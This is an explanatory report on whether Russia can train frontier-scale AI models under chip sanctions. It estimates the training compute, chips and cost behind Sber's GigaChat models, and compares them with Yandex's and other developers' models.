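# Russia's ability to train frontier-scale AI under sanctions

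## What does frontier-scale training require, and what do the sanctions block?

Sanctions have prevented Russian companies from legally buying advanced AI chips since 2022, but these companies still develop large language models. In November 2026, Sber, the country's largest bank, which is state-controlled, released GigaChat 4, a model with 708 billion parameters. Whether Russia could train a model as strong as those of the leading American laboratories depends on the scale of training required and on which of the inputs foreign governments can withhold.

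### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training from scratch starts with random parameters. A computer runs text through the function in small pieces called tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), compares each predicted next token with the actual one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this stage pretraining and the average remaining error the pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

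Post-training comes next. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Models learn to solve science problems and write code at this stage, and the gains can be large. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's data, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

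Instead of training a model from scratch, a company can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its finished parameters, and continue training it on new text, say in Russian. This process, called continued pretraining, requires compute only for the new tokens, so a good model made this way is weak evidence that its maker could have produced the base model too.

### Counting the operations

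The usual measure of a training run is the number of additions and multiplications in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues popularised in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so two operations become six. (The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which is a minor omission except with very long texts.)

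The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixture-of-experts models. Their parameters are split into blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones a token passes through. In an older "dense" model, every parameter is active.

A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, and is trained on 1 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give an answer ten times too high. The developer's accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic) has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, but no chip sustains its peak for long because it spends time waiting for data. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable figure. At 40%, one chip would need 1.5 × 10^8 seconds,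 or almost five years. A thousand chips would finish in under two days if they could hold the same utilisation.

The compute needed to train a model depends on its active parameters and the number of training tokens, so it cannot be estimated from a total parameter count like GigaChat 4's 708 billion. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained the largest Llama 3 model, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Later that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active. Its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Meta's figure.

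### Why the chips have to work as one machine

Training requires many accelerators for memory as well as speed. With common training methods, developers must store around 16 bytes for each parameter, counting the parameter itself and the running statistics used to adjust it. The hypothetical model above would need 1.6 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill twenty of them and leave no room for the text it is processing. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the inactive parameters must still be stored.

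Chips training a model together must exchange results at every step, many times a minute, and slow connections leave them idle much of the time. A thousand accelerators scattered over a dozen offices are therefore much less useful for training than a thousand in one hall with fast links, so the number of chips in a country overstates what it can train.

Failures also interrupt large training runs. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, about one every three hours. After each one, the run had to restart from its last saved copy. Meta still achieved a utilisation of roughly 38 to 43%, but that required staff who could quickly find a faulty chip or cable among thousands and had software ready to route around it. An unsteady power supply would cause more of these interruptions.

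### Three yardsticks for the frontier

"Frontier scale" can mean the compute used in the final training run, the size of the largest cluster, or all the computing power a developer uses. A developer behind the frontier looks far smaller by the last two measures than by the first.

Final-run compute is the most quoted figure and lately the most surprising. Kaplan said in December 2026, as Radar Digital reported, that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. A LessWrong forum post, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that many of the models took considerably less and that an Anthropic researcher has since said the figure includes post-training. In a reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and guessed at about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP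 for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027. That is one informed outsider's guess, but 10^26 FLOP does seem typical for a strong 2026 model and probably too low for the strongest.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 of the chips in the example, which are close to an H100 in speed, running for 90 days at the same 40% utilisation.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company filings. In September 2026, it ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first among operating sites, with 946 megawatts of IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had passed it with 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. For comparison, San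 Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top sites is uncertain.

H100-equivalents measure training capacity better than megawatts do, because chips differ in how much arithmetic they do with the same electricity. A site's H100-equivalents are the number of H100 chips that would match its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, with a capital cost of $35.8 billion, and projects 1.82 million for early 2027. By this measure, Colossus 2 was still the world's largest site in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so any fixed target for a country trying to catch up is soon out of date.

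The 10^26 FLOP run is small by comparison. It would occupy 3% of Colossus 2 for three months, or the whole site for less than three days if one run could use all of it efficiently. In practice, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor share the site. At Colossus 2's average cost and power draw per H100-equivalent, 32,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1 billion and draw 27 megawatts. Older chips would draw more. A billion dollars is a large sum for most companies, but quite a few governments could afford it.

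The third yardstick is total compute: everything a developer uses for experiments, final runs, post-training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
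| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

These estimates have wide ranges (1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI) and are already a year old. OpenAI's fleet grew about seventeenfold in the two years before that date, and the company has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

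Much of this goes to research rather than to serving customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and use. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most research compute does not go into the final training runs behind released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to those final runs. The rest went to trial runs to see which methods still work at larger scale, generating artificial training data, and more basic research.

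Final-run compute makes the frontier look so near because it leaves out the experiments that come before the final run. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, running for a year at 40% utilisation, would perform about 10^28 operations, the equivalent of a hundred runs of 10^26. Experiments rarely use chips that well, so the real number is lower, but still equivalent to dozens of runs. Kaplan attributes the low compute of recent Claude models to fast progress in algorithms. Laboratories make that progress by running experiments, so another developer could use the same 10^26 FLOP with older methods and end up with a clearly worse model.

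A follower can partly get around this by reading published papers, studying open-weight models and skipping the dead ends. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of chips pushes laboratories towards risky ideas that save compute, and credits DeepSeek with several that worked. But the same analysis adds that a new method often can be shown to work only at large scale, and testing it there takes the chips that the follower lacks. So 10^26 FLOP is a fair test of whether a country can carry out one serious run, but not of whether it can keep up.

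### What the sanctions forbid

Export controls follow goods. Blocking sanctions follow people and companies, whatever they are trying to buy. Russia's AI developers face both, and the main measures came in this order:

| Date | Measure | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | US Commerce Department rule, 87 FR 12226 | Anyone handling US goods, or foreign goods made with US technology | Sending listed electronics, computers and other technology to Russia without a licence |
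| 25 February 2022 | EU second package, amending Regulation 833/2014 | People and companies in the EU | Supplying dual-use goods and advanced technology to anyone in Russia |
| 6 April 2022 | US Treasury's blocking of Sber | US persons, and indirectly foreign banks | Nearly all dealings with Sber and firms it owns by half or more |
| 21 July 2022 | EU asset freeze on Sber | People and companies in the EU | Providing Sber with money or goods |
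| 26 August 2022 | US Commerce Department letter to Nvidia | Nvidia | Exporting A100 and H100 chips, or later equivalents, to Russia or China without a licence |
| 17 October 2023 | US advanced-chip rule | Exporters and re-exporters of such chips | Unlicensed shipments to a much longer list of countries, and to firms with headquarters in Russia wherever they operate |
| 23 October 2025 | EU nineteenth package | Providers in the EU | Selling AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian state and Russian companies |

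The United States sanctioned the Russian supercomputer maker T-Platforms in 2013, and restrictions on technology with military uses followed in 2014. The February 2022 rule is much broader. It covers seven categories of the US control list, including electronics and computers. The Commerce Department refuses licences by default, with case-by-case exceptions for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian aid.

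US export controls reach beyond American soil through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for a chip made abroad if its makers used listed American technology, software or equipment. Epifanova (2023), in *Tech Sanctions Against Russia*, an analysis for the German Council on Foreign Relations, calls it the most sweeping of the controls and notes that Washington had never before applied it to a whole country. Almost all high-end chips are made with American design software or tools. An accelerator made in Taiwan, built into a server in Malaysia and sold by a dealer in Dubai therefore still needs a licence before it can go to Moscow, and on paper many Chinese chips do as well. The rule's weak point is that it applies to companies that know where the goods are going, so a dishonest middleman has good reason to hide the destination from them.

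The withdrawals of TSMC and Nvidia mattered most. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made Russia's own Baikal and Elbrus processors, stopped supplying Russian customers within days of the invasion. Nvidia halted sales in March 2022 and closed its Russian business that October. Such complete exits were unusual. Epifanova found that only a small share of Western technology companies had fully left the Russian market by mid-2023.

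US export controls alone might let a Russian company rent accelerators that it could never import, because they have long treated the remote use of a chip in a foreign data centre as a service rather than an export. But Sber can't rent them from an American provider, because US blocking sanctions bar American companies from dealing with it. Since June 2024 the US Treasury has also been able to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Sber, which makes it harder for Sber to pay a provider in a third country. A Russian developer that the US has not blocked faces fewer obstacles, though the EU closed the gap in its own rules with its nineteenth sanctions package.

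The August 2022 letter changed little in direct trade with Russia, where Nvidia told investors it had no customers. The October 2023 rule had more effect because it covered countries through which Russia could obtain chips. It set a threshold of 4,800 on a score that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 scores 4,992 and an H100 about 15,800. Chips above the threshold now needed a US licence for export to Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates as well as Russia, so a Russian buyer's suppliers in those two countries also needed US approval to get them. A January 2025 rule would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

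The EU's later sanctions packages similarly extended from Russia to its suppliers. The eleventh, in June 2023, allowed the EU to restrict exports to countries that pass goods on to Russia. The twelfth, that December, required exporters of sensitive goods to prohibit re-export to Russia in many of their contracts. Enforcement is less uniform than in the United States because the EU agrees on the restrictions jointly, but each member state applies them itself.

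The American measures stay in force until Washington withdraws them, while the EU's trade restrictions lapse unless the member states renew them every six months. The chip controls, the foreign direct product rule and the blocking of Sber should therefore all still apply in December 2026. This is an inference from how the measures work, and a new sanctions package, licence or delisting during 2026 could have changed the details.

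The sanctions cover only some of what training needs. They target accelerators and, for Sber, rented computing. They do not restrict Russian electricity or stop an engineer in Moscow from reading a published paper or downloading an open-weight model.

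## How large are the models that Sber has trained?

Sber's engineers drew heavily on published research, much of it Chinese, to design the GigaChat models. How much compute Sber used to train them depends on whether it also started from another developer's parameters. The models' sizes are easy to check because Sber publishes the parameters of its largest ones. It has published less about training tokens, so the compute estimates are rougher.

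### From 20 billion parameters to 708 billion

The first GigaChat model whose training Sber described in detail is small, with 20 billion parameters, about 3.3 billion of them active. *GigaChat Family* (2025), from Sber's subsidiary SaluteDevices, reports that this mixture-of-experts model was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, but the paper's breakdown by source adds up to about 8.3 trillion. The paper also gives 8,000 training steps of about 16 million tokens each, which would total only 0.13 trillion tokens, so the step count is probably a misprint. The gap between 8.3 and 9.5 trillion makes little difference to a compute estimate.

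The breakdown also shows why the size of a text collection is a poor guide to the number of tokens a model is trained on. The team ran its 230 billion tokens of code through the model between five and six times. Its whole collection came to about 5.3 trillion tokens, counting each text once.

Sber already had stronger proprietary models at the time, GigaChat 2 Pro and Max, so the jump from 20 billion to 702 billion parameters later that year makes its models seem to have grown faster than they probably did.

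That jump came in November 2025 with GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which has 36 billion active parameters. Sber released it while it was still in training, according to Business Report (2025). GigaChat 3.1 Ultra followed in March 2026 at the same size. Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, lists more training on hard subjects such as physics and medicine, and a new stage of direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

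The next flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, was smaller, with 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active. IT Brief UK covered its launch on 7 July 2026. GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November and returned to the earlier size, with 708 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Number format | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
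| GigaChat-A3B | 2025 paper | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | 9.5 trillion (8.3 by source) | Released in 16-bit and 8-bit | MIT |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | Perhaps 14 trillion | Released in 16-bit and 8-bit | MIT |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | As GigaChat 3, plus further training | Preference stage in 8-bit | MIT |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | Probably about 11 trillion | All training stages in 8-bit | MIT |
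| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | 20 trillion (target) | Released in 16-bit and 8-bit | MIT |

The 14 trillion tokens listed for GigaChat 3 is the least reliable figure in the table, because it comes from SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, an entry in a software catalogue. Sber's own model card for version 3.1 mentions about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text (text written by language models) but gives no total.

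The figures for the two latest models come from Antipov (2026), *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab that draws on Sber's technical report. Antipov writes that Sber raised its pretraining target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, but does not name the model that had the lower target. It is probably GigaChat 3.5, because the article compares GigaChat 4 with that model throughout. Sber may also have stopped training before reaching its target.

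The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models. Alongside GigaChat 4, Sber released a smaller, 37-billion-parameter version with a noncommercial licence for individuals (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*).

### What Sber took from Chinese designs

In its release notes, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, Sber calls GigaChat 3 "inspired by DeepSeek V3". Both are mixture-of-experts models with about 700 billion parameters, of which 36 or 37 billion are active, and both use latent attention and multi-token prediction.

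Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. While the model generates an answer, the computer stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in every layer: a key, which helps to find the token, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. These lists make up the KV cache, which grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024 to shrink the cache. With this method, the computer stores one short compressed list for each token and computes the keys and values from it.

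Multi-token prediction adds small modules, called heads, that learn to predict tokens beyond the next one. This gives the model more to learn from each text and speeds up generation. The heads draft upcoming tokens, the main model checks them in a single pass, and the software keeps those that match the model's own predictions. GigaChat 3.5 has two such heads, up from one in GigaChat 3, and Sber reports that they make generation up to 2.2 times as fast.

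Sber also kept DeepSeek's arrangement of experts. Each expert layer in DeepSeek-V3 sends a token through eight of its 256 experts, plus one more that every token uses. Antipov gives the same numbers for GigaChat 4. *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4*, an outside developer's compressed copy of GigaChat 3.5, also reports 256 experts with eight chosen, and three ordinary dense layers at the start, as in DeepSeek-V3.

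GigaChat 4 adds DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek released in September 2025. With ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. With sparse attention, a small component that needs little computation first scores the earlier tokens, and the model runs the full calculation only on the highest-scoring ones. This saves a lot of computation at the maximum text length, which Sber raised from about 262,000 tokens in GigaChat 3.5 to just over a million in GigaChat 4.

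### What Sber built itself

GigaChat 3.5 departs further from DeepSeek's design. Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, describes a hybrid in which some layers use latent attention and the rest use linear attention. A linear-attention layer updates a fixed-size table with each token instead of adding to a cache, so its memory use stays the same however long the text becomes.

A fixed-size table can't hold everything, but Gated DeltaNet, the variety Sber chose, makes better use of the space. Before writing a new entry, the layer looks up what the table already returns for that key and writes only the correction. A learned multiplier, called a gate, fades older entries. The remaining latent-attention layers keep exact access to earlier passages. Sber reports that the hybrid needs about a quarter of the cache per token and fits just over twice as much text into the same memory.

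Other organizations developed the components. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia published Gated DeltaNet in 2024, and the Chinese developer Moonshot combined a refined version of it with latent attention in a 48-billion-parameter model in 2025. The GigaChat team's announcement claims only that its model is the first open hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and latent attention with hundreds of billions of parameters.

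Designs that train smoothly when small can become unstable when large. A few internal signals grow enormous and the prediction error suddenly jumps. Large models often route much of their signal through a single token or feature, which holds the overall scale steady but adds noise. Sber's remedy is GatedNorm, a gate after the step that normalises signals between layers. The gate starts near 1, so it changes almost nothing at first, and training then lowers it wherever a signal needs damping. A second gate turns down overly strong output from the attention layers, an idea Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025. The GigaChat team says the hybrid would not have trained reliably at this size without such measures.

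Sber also used 8-bit numbers (FP8) at every stage of training GigaChat 3.5. Most developers have used 16-bit numbers for training. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values, so rounding errors can accumulate and spoil a training run. To deal with this, developers rescale small blocks of numbers and do the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

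DeepSeek had already shown in 2024 that 8-bit training works for a very large model, but Sber still had to write its own kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each calculation on a chip. Sber had already tried 8-bit training in the preference stage of GigaChat 3.1. Its engineers found that this recovered the quality lost by compressing a finished model to 8 bits, and sometimes beat the 16-bit result.

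GigaChat 4's attention design is less clear. Antipov mentions DeepSeek's sparse attention. Sber's press material in ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026) describes a proprietary architecture with linear attention. These accounts can both be true if Sber kept the linear layers of GigaChat 3.5 and used DeepSeek's sparse attention in the others.

Sber's own contribution is mostly engineering. It combined ideas that others had published in an untried way and kept the result stable at 432 billion parameters. This is good evidence of its staff's skill, because a published design doesn't include the fixes that a new combination needs during a long training run.

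### Did Sber train them from scratch?

If Sber had started GigaChat 4 from DeepSeek's parameters, 20 trillion tokens could be a gross overstatement of the training it did.

Sber denies having done this with GigaChat 3, stating in its release notes that it trained both models of that generation "without initialization from third-party weights". Outsiders had little evidence with which to check this claim for the 702-billion-parameter model. Sber publishes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name ai-sage. In November 2025, its list there, *GigaChat3* (2025), included a base model for the small 10-billion-parameter version, but only the version trained to answer users for the large one. The close match with DeepSeek-V3's design made suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show that Sber copied the parameters.

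Sber released much more with GigaChat 3.5. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* includes the base model from before post-training and a set of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Antipov reports that Sber again published a base model and intermediate results with GigaChat 4.

Checkpoints are the better evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch. A model that starts from random parameters predicts almost nothing correctly at first and improves over trillions of tokens, so its early checkpoints should perform poorly. One that starts from DeepSeek's parameters would be competent almost immediately. A developer could hide this by leaving out the earliest checkpoints, but it would be hard to fake a convincing full sequence.

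Researchers can compare the base model's parameters directly with those of other models. The parameters of two models that started from different random numbers should not closely match, while a model that began as a copy usually keeps traces of the original even after a lot of further training. In July 2025, an anonymous group used such a comparison to argue that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, so this kind of test can leave a model's origin in dispute.

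Few people seem to have tried either check on GigaChat. Hugging Face listed 8 downloads of GigaChat 3.5's checkpoints in a month, compared with 552 of the finished model. The site's counter misses some downloads, but interest was clearly low. The checkpoints therefore support Sber's claim mainly because publishing them would have been unwise if the claim were false.

The unusual design of GigaChat 3.5 also supports Sber's claim that it trained the model from scratch. No other developer had released a model of that size with the same mix of layers, so Sber had no existing parameters to copy directly. Engineers can convert a model to a different design by removing experts, replacing attention layers and retraining the result, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. Sber could have done this, but its publication of the training checkpoints makes this less likely.

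The tokenizer of the 20-billion-parameter model, the program that cuts text into tokens, suggests that Sber trained the model from scratch. The team built its own after testing more than a hundred candidates, and designed it around Russian words and computer code. If the team had adapted an existing model, it would have had to retrain the tables that link tokens to the model's internal numbers. That is feasible, but a team trying to save effort would probably have avoided it.

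Sber very likely trained GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4 from scratch. It probably trained GigaChat 3 from scratch too, though the evidence for that relies more on Sber's own claims.

Even so, Sber may have depended on foreign models for some of its data. The 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens in the GigaChat 3 training data include questions and answers based on existing texts, notes added inside documents, and millions of mathematics and programming problems with solutions. Sber's model card does not name the models that generated them. If a Chinese open-weight model produced much of this text, GigaChat gained some of its abilities from that model, and an estimate of Sber's training compute would not include the compute used to train it.

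### How much compute did the training take?

With the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, GigaChat 4's planned pretraining comes to

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

and that of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, at 11 trillion tokens, to

6 × (28 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

GigaChat 3 Ultra falls between them, at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP if the catalogue's figure of 14 trillion tokens is right, or 2.4 × 10^24 if the figure is 11 trillion. The 20-billion-parameter model took about 1.9 × 10^23. GigaChat 4 used about 26 times as much compute as that first model, one and a half times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and about an eighth as much as the largest Llama 3. Its training compute is about a twentieth of the 10^26 FLOP that seems typical of a strong 2026 model.

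If Sber used H100s and each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, training GigaChat 4 would take about 3.4 million GPU-hours, or about 1,600 H100s running for 90 days. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours, or about 600 H100s for the same period.

The assumption about chips is reasonable. Sber's team wrote its 8-bit programs partly in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. The team also tested GigaChat 3.1 on 32 H100s, according to its benchmark submission, MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026).

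Utilisation is harder to pin down, and the chip count moves in inverse proportion to it:

| Useful operations per second per H100 | Share of 16-bit peak | GigaChat 4: GPU-hours | GigaChat 4: H100s for 90 days | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra: GPU-hours | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra: H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^14 | 20% | 6.8 million | 3,200 | 2.6 million | 1,200 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 30% | 4.6 million | 2,100 | 1.7 million | 800 |
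| 4 × 10^14 | 40% | 3.4 million | 1,600 | 1.3 million | 600 |
| 6 × 10^14 | 60% | 2.3 million | 1,050 | 0.9 million | 400 |

The efficiency in the last row looks too high for a real run, but 8-bit training makes it conceivable, because 60% of the 16-bit peak is only 30% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3 is a more useful guide. DeepSeek reported that pretraining it took 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. That is about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, which DeepSeek achieved with a design similar to GigaChat 4's, 8-bit arithmetic and engineers known for getting a lot out of their hardware. At that rate, GigaChat 4 would have taken 4 million GPU-hours, or about 1,850 chips for 90 days, though Sber may well have been less efficient and needed more.

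The 90 days are only a convention. Sber released GigaChat 4 on the 142nd day after the coverage of GigaChat 3.5's launch. If it spent that whole time pretraining GigaChat 4, about 1,000 H100s would have been enough at 40% utilisation. The two runs together took 4.7 million GPU-hours, which fewer than 550 H100s could supply by running nonstop for a year. A few hundred chips could have trained these models slowly, so the models alone don't prove that Sber has thousands.

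However, training requires a minimum number of chips, because their memory must hold the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, GigaChat 4 needs about 11 terabytes during training, or at least 140 H100s, not counting memory for the text being processed. Eight-bit methods can reduce this somewhat.

### What the estimate leaves out

The rule of six covers only the compute for one successful pass through the pretraining data. Sber used more than that, and the largest omission is probably experiments. The GigaChat team reports running more than 1,500 of them to refine the recipe for GigaChat 3.5. If the average experiment used a thousandth of the final run's compute, the experiments together used one and a half times as much as the run itself. If the average was a hundredth, they used fifteen times as much, which seems implausible for a developer of Sber's size. In 2024, about a tenth of OpenAI's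 research spending went to the final runs of released models. The same split would put Sber's total at about ten times its final run, which is probably too high for a company that can start from published designs.

Post-training adds less compute, though its share is growing. GigaChat 3.5 was trained further on selected data, then through imitation of good answers, preference optimisation and, for the first time in the family, reinforcement learning on answers generated during training. DeepSeek spent well under 1% of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours on post-training, but for V3.2 a year later it reported using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. At a tenth of pretraining, GigaChat 4's post-training would add 340,000 GPU-hours. GigaChat 4 can carry out tasks of over a hundred steps, and training for such work tends to take a lot of compute because the model must attempt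 whole tasks many times.

Training a model to handle long texts takes additional tokens. The 2025 team used about 1.8 trillion, adding almost a fifth to its pretraining, and later concluded that a few thousand steps would have been enough instead of tens of thousands. Sber had presumably learned from that by the time it extended GigaChat 4's context window to a million tokens.

Generating the synthetic data also took chip time. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter to generate, a third as many as training on it. If a model with 30 billion active parameters generated all 5.5 trillion tokens, that would have taken 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, around a tenth of GigaChat 3's training compute. Generation usually uses chips less fully than training does, so its share of chip time could be larger.

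Failed runs and restarts are the hardest to estimate. Sber's stability problems with the hybrid design suggest that some large runs went wrong. A reasonable guess is that the chips did two to four times the work of GigaChat 4's final training run, or roughly 7 to 14 million GPU-hours in total.

### What did GigaChat 4 cost?

Three days before the launch, experts estimated the cost of developing the model at 4 to 6 billion rubles, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). That is $50 million to $75 million at roughly 80 rubles to the dollar.

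At ordinary rental prices, the final run would account for only a small part of the experts' figure. DeepSeek valued its GPU-hours at $2 each in 2024. At that price, 3.4 million GPU-hours cost about $7 million, or 550 million rubles, and the experts' figure is seven to eleven times higher. Chips are more expensive in Russia, but even at $5 an hour the run would cost only $17 million.

Development can include salaries, data, experiments and post-training as well as the training run. Computing alone would cost $35 million to $70 million for 7 to 14 million GPU-hours at $5 each. The experts could also have counted the purchase of the machines, which Sber could reuse for its next model. At the roughly $32,000 per H100-equivalent that Colossus 2 cost, 1,600 H100s would come to about $51 million, just inside the experts' range.

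## Do Yandex and other Russian developers train their own models?

Yandex, Russia's largest search company, built its 2025 flagship on a Chinese open-weight model and trained a smaller model from scratch in 2026. T-Bank, a large private bank, builds on Chinese models. Sber therefore appears to be the only Russian developer that has trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from scratch.

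### What Yandex's flagship models are

Yandex has two families of language models. YandexGPT is the older one, and Yandex introduced the other, Alice AI, in October 2025 for its assistant Alice. In early 2026, Yandex Cloud's product page *Yandex AI Studio* listed Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT 5.1 Pro and YandexGPT 5 Lite.

Alice AI LLM began as Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report by Yandex's Alice AI Team, confirms this and says Yandex continued the pretraining on "several trillion tokens", with an emphasis on Russian. The report gives neither an exact token count nor a compute figure. Training on each trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so three to five trillion would take 4 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

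Alibaba had already done most of the pretraining. It trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. That comes to about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the 235-billion-parameter version. Yandex therefore contributed roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute in its flagship. Sber needed almost exactly as much compute for GigaChat 4 as Alibaba used for that version of Qwen3.

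Much less is known about YandexGPT 5.1 Pro. LLM Reference's catalogue entry, *YandexGPT 5.1 Pro*, dates the model to August 2025 and lists no parameter count. Yandex has kept the weights private, so outsiders can't check where they came from, and there are no figures from which to estimate compute. The same is true of Alice AI LLM Flash, a cheaper model for business documents that launched in May 2026 (www1.ru, *Yandex challenges GPT*, 2026). Engineers at Sber, a Yandex competitor, complained in *GigaChat Family* that YandexGPT lacked transparency about training methods and architecture, a criticism that is fair for the Pro models.

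YandexGPT 5 Lite is an open 8-billion-parameter model. Yandex trained it on 15 trillion tokens and then on another 320 billion higher-quality tokens, according to Featherless AI's *yandex/YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain*. That is far more text than is normally needed to continue training an existing model, so Yandex almost certainly trained this one from scratch.

| Model | Date | Starting point | Total parameters | Active parameters | Yandex's own training tokens | Estimated compute for those tokens |
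|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | February 2025 | Almost certainly random parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15.3 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| YandexGPT 5.1 Pro | August 2025 | Unclear | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No inputs |
| Alice AI LLM | October 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | "Several trillion" | 4 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Alice AI LLM Flash | May 2026 | Unclear | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No inputs |
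| Alice AI Foundation | September 2026 | Random parameters | 80 billion | 3 billion | 18.1 trillion | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |

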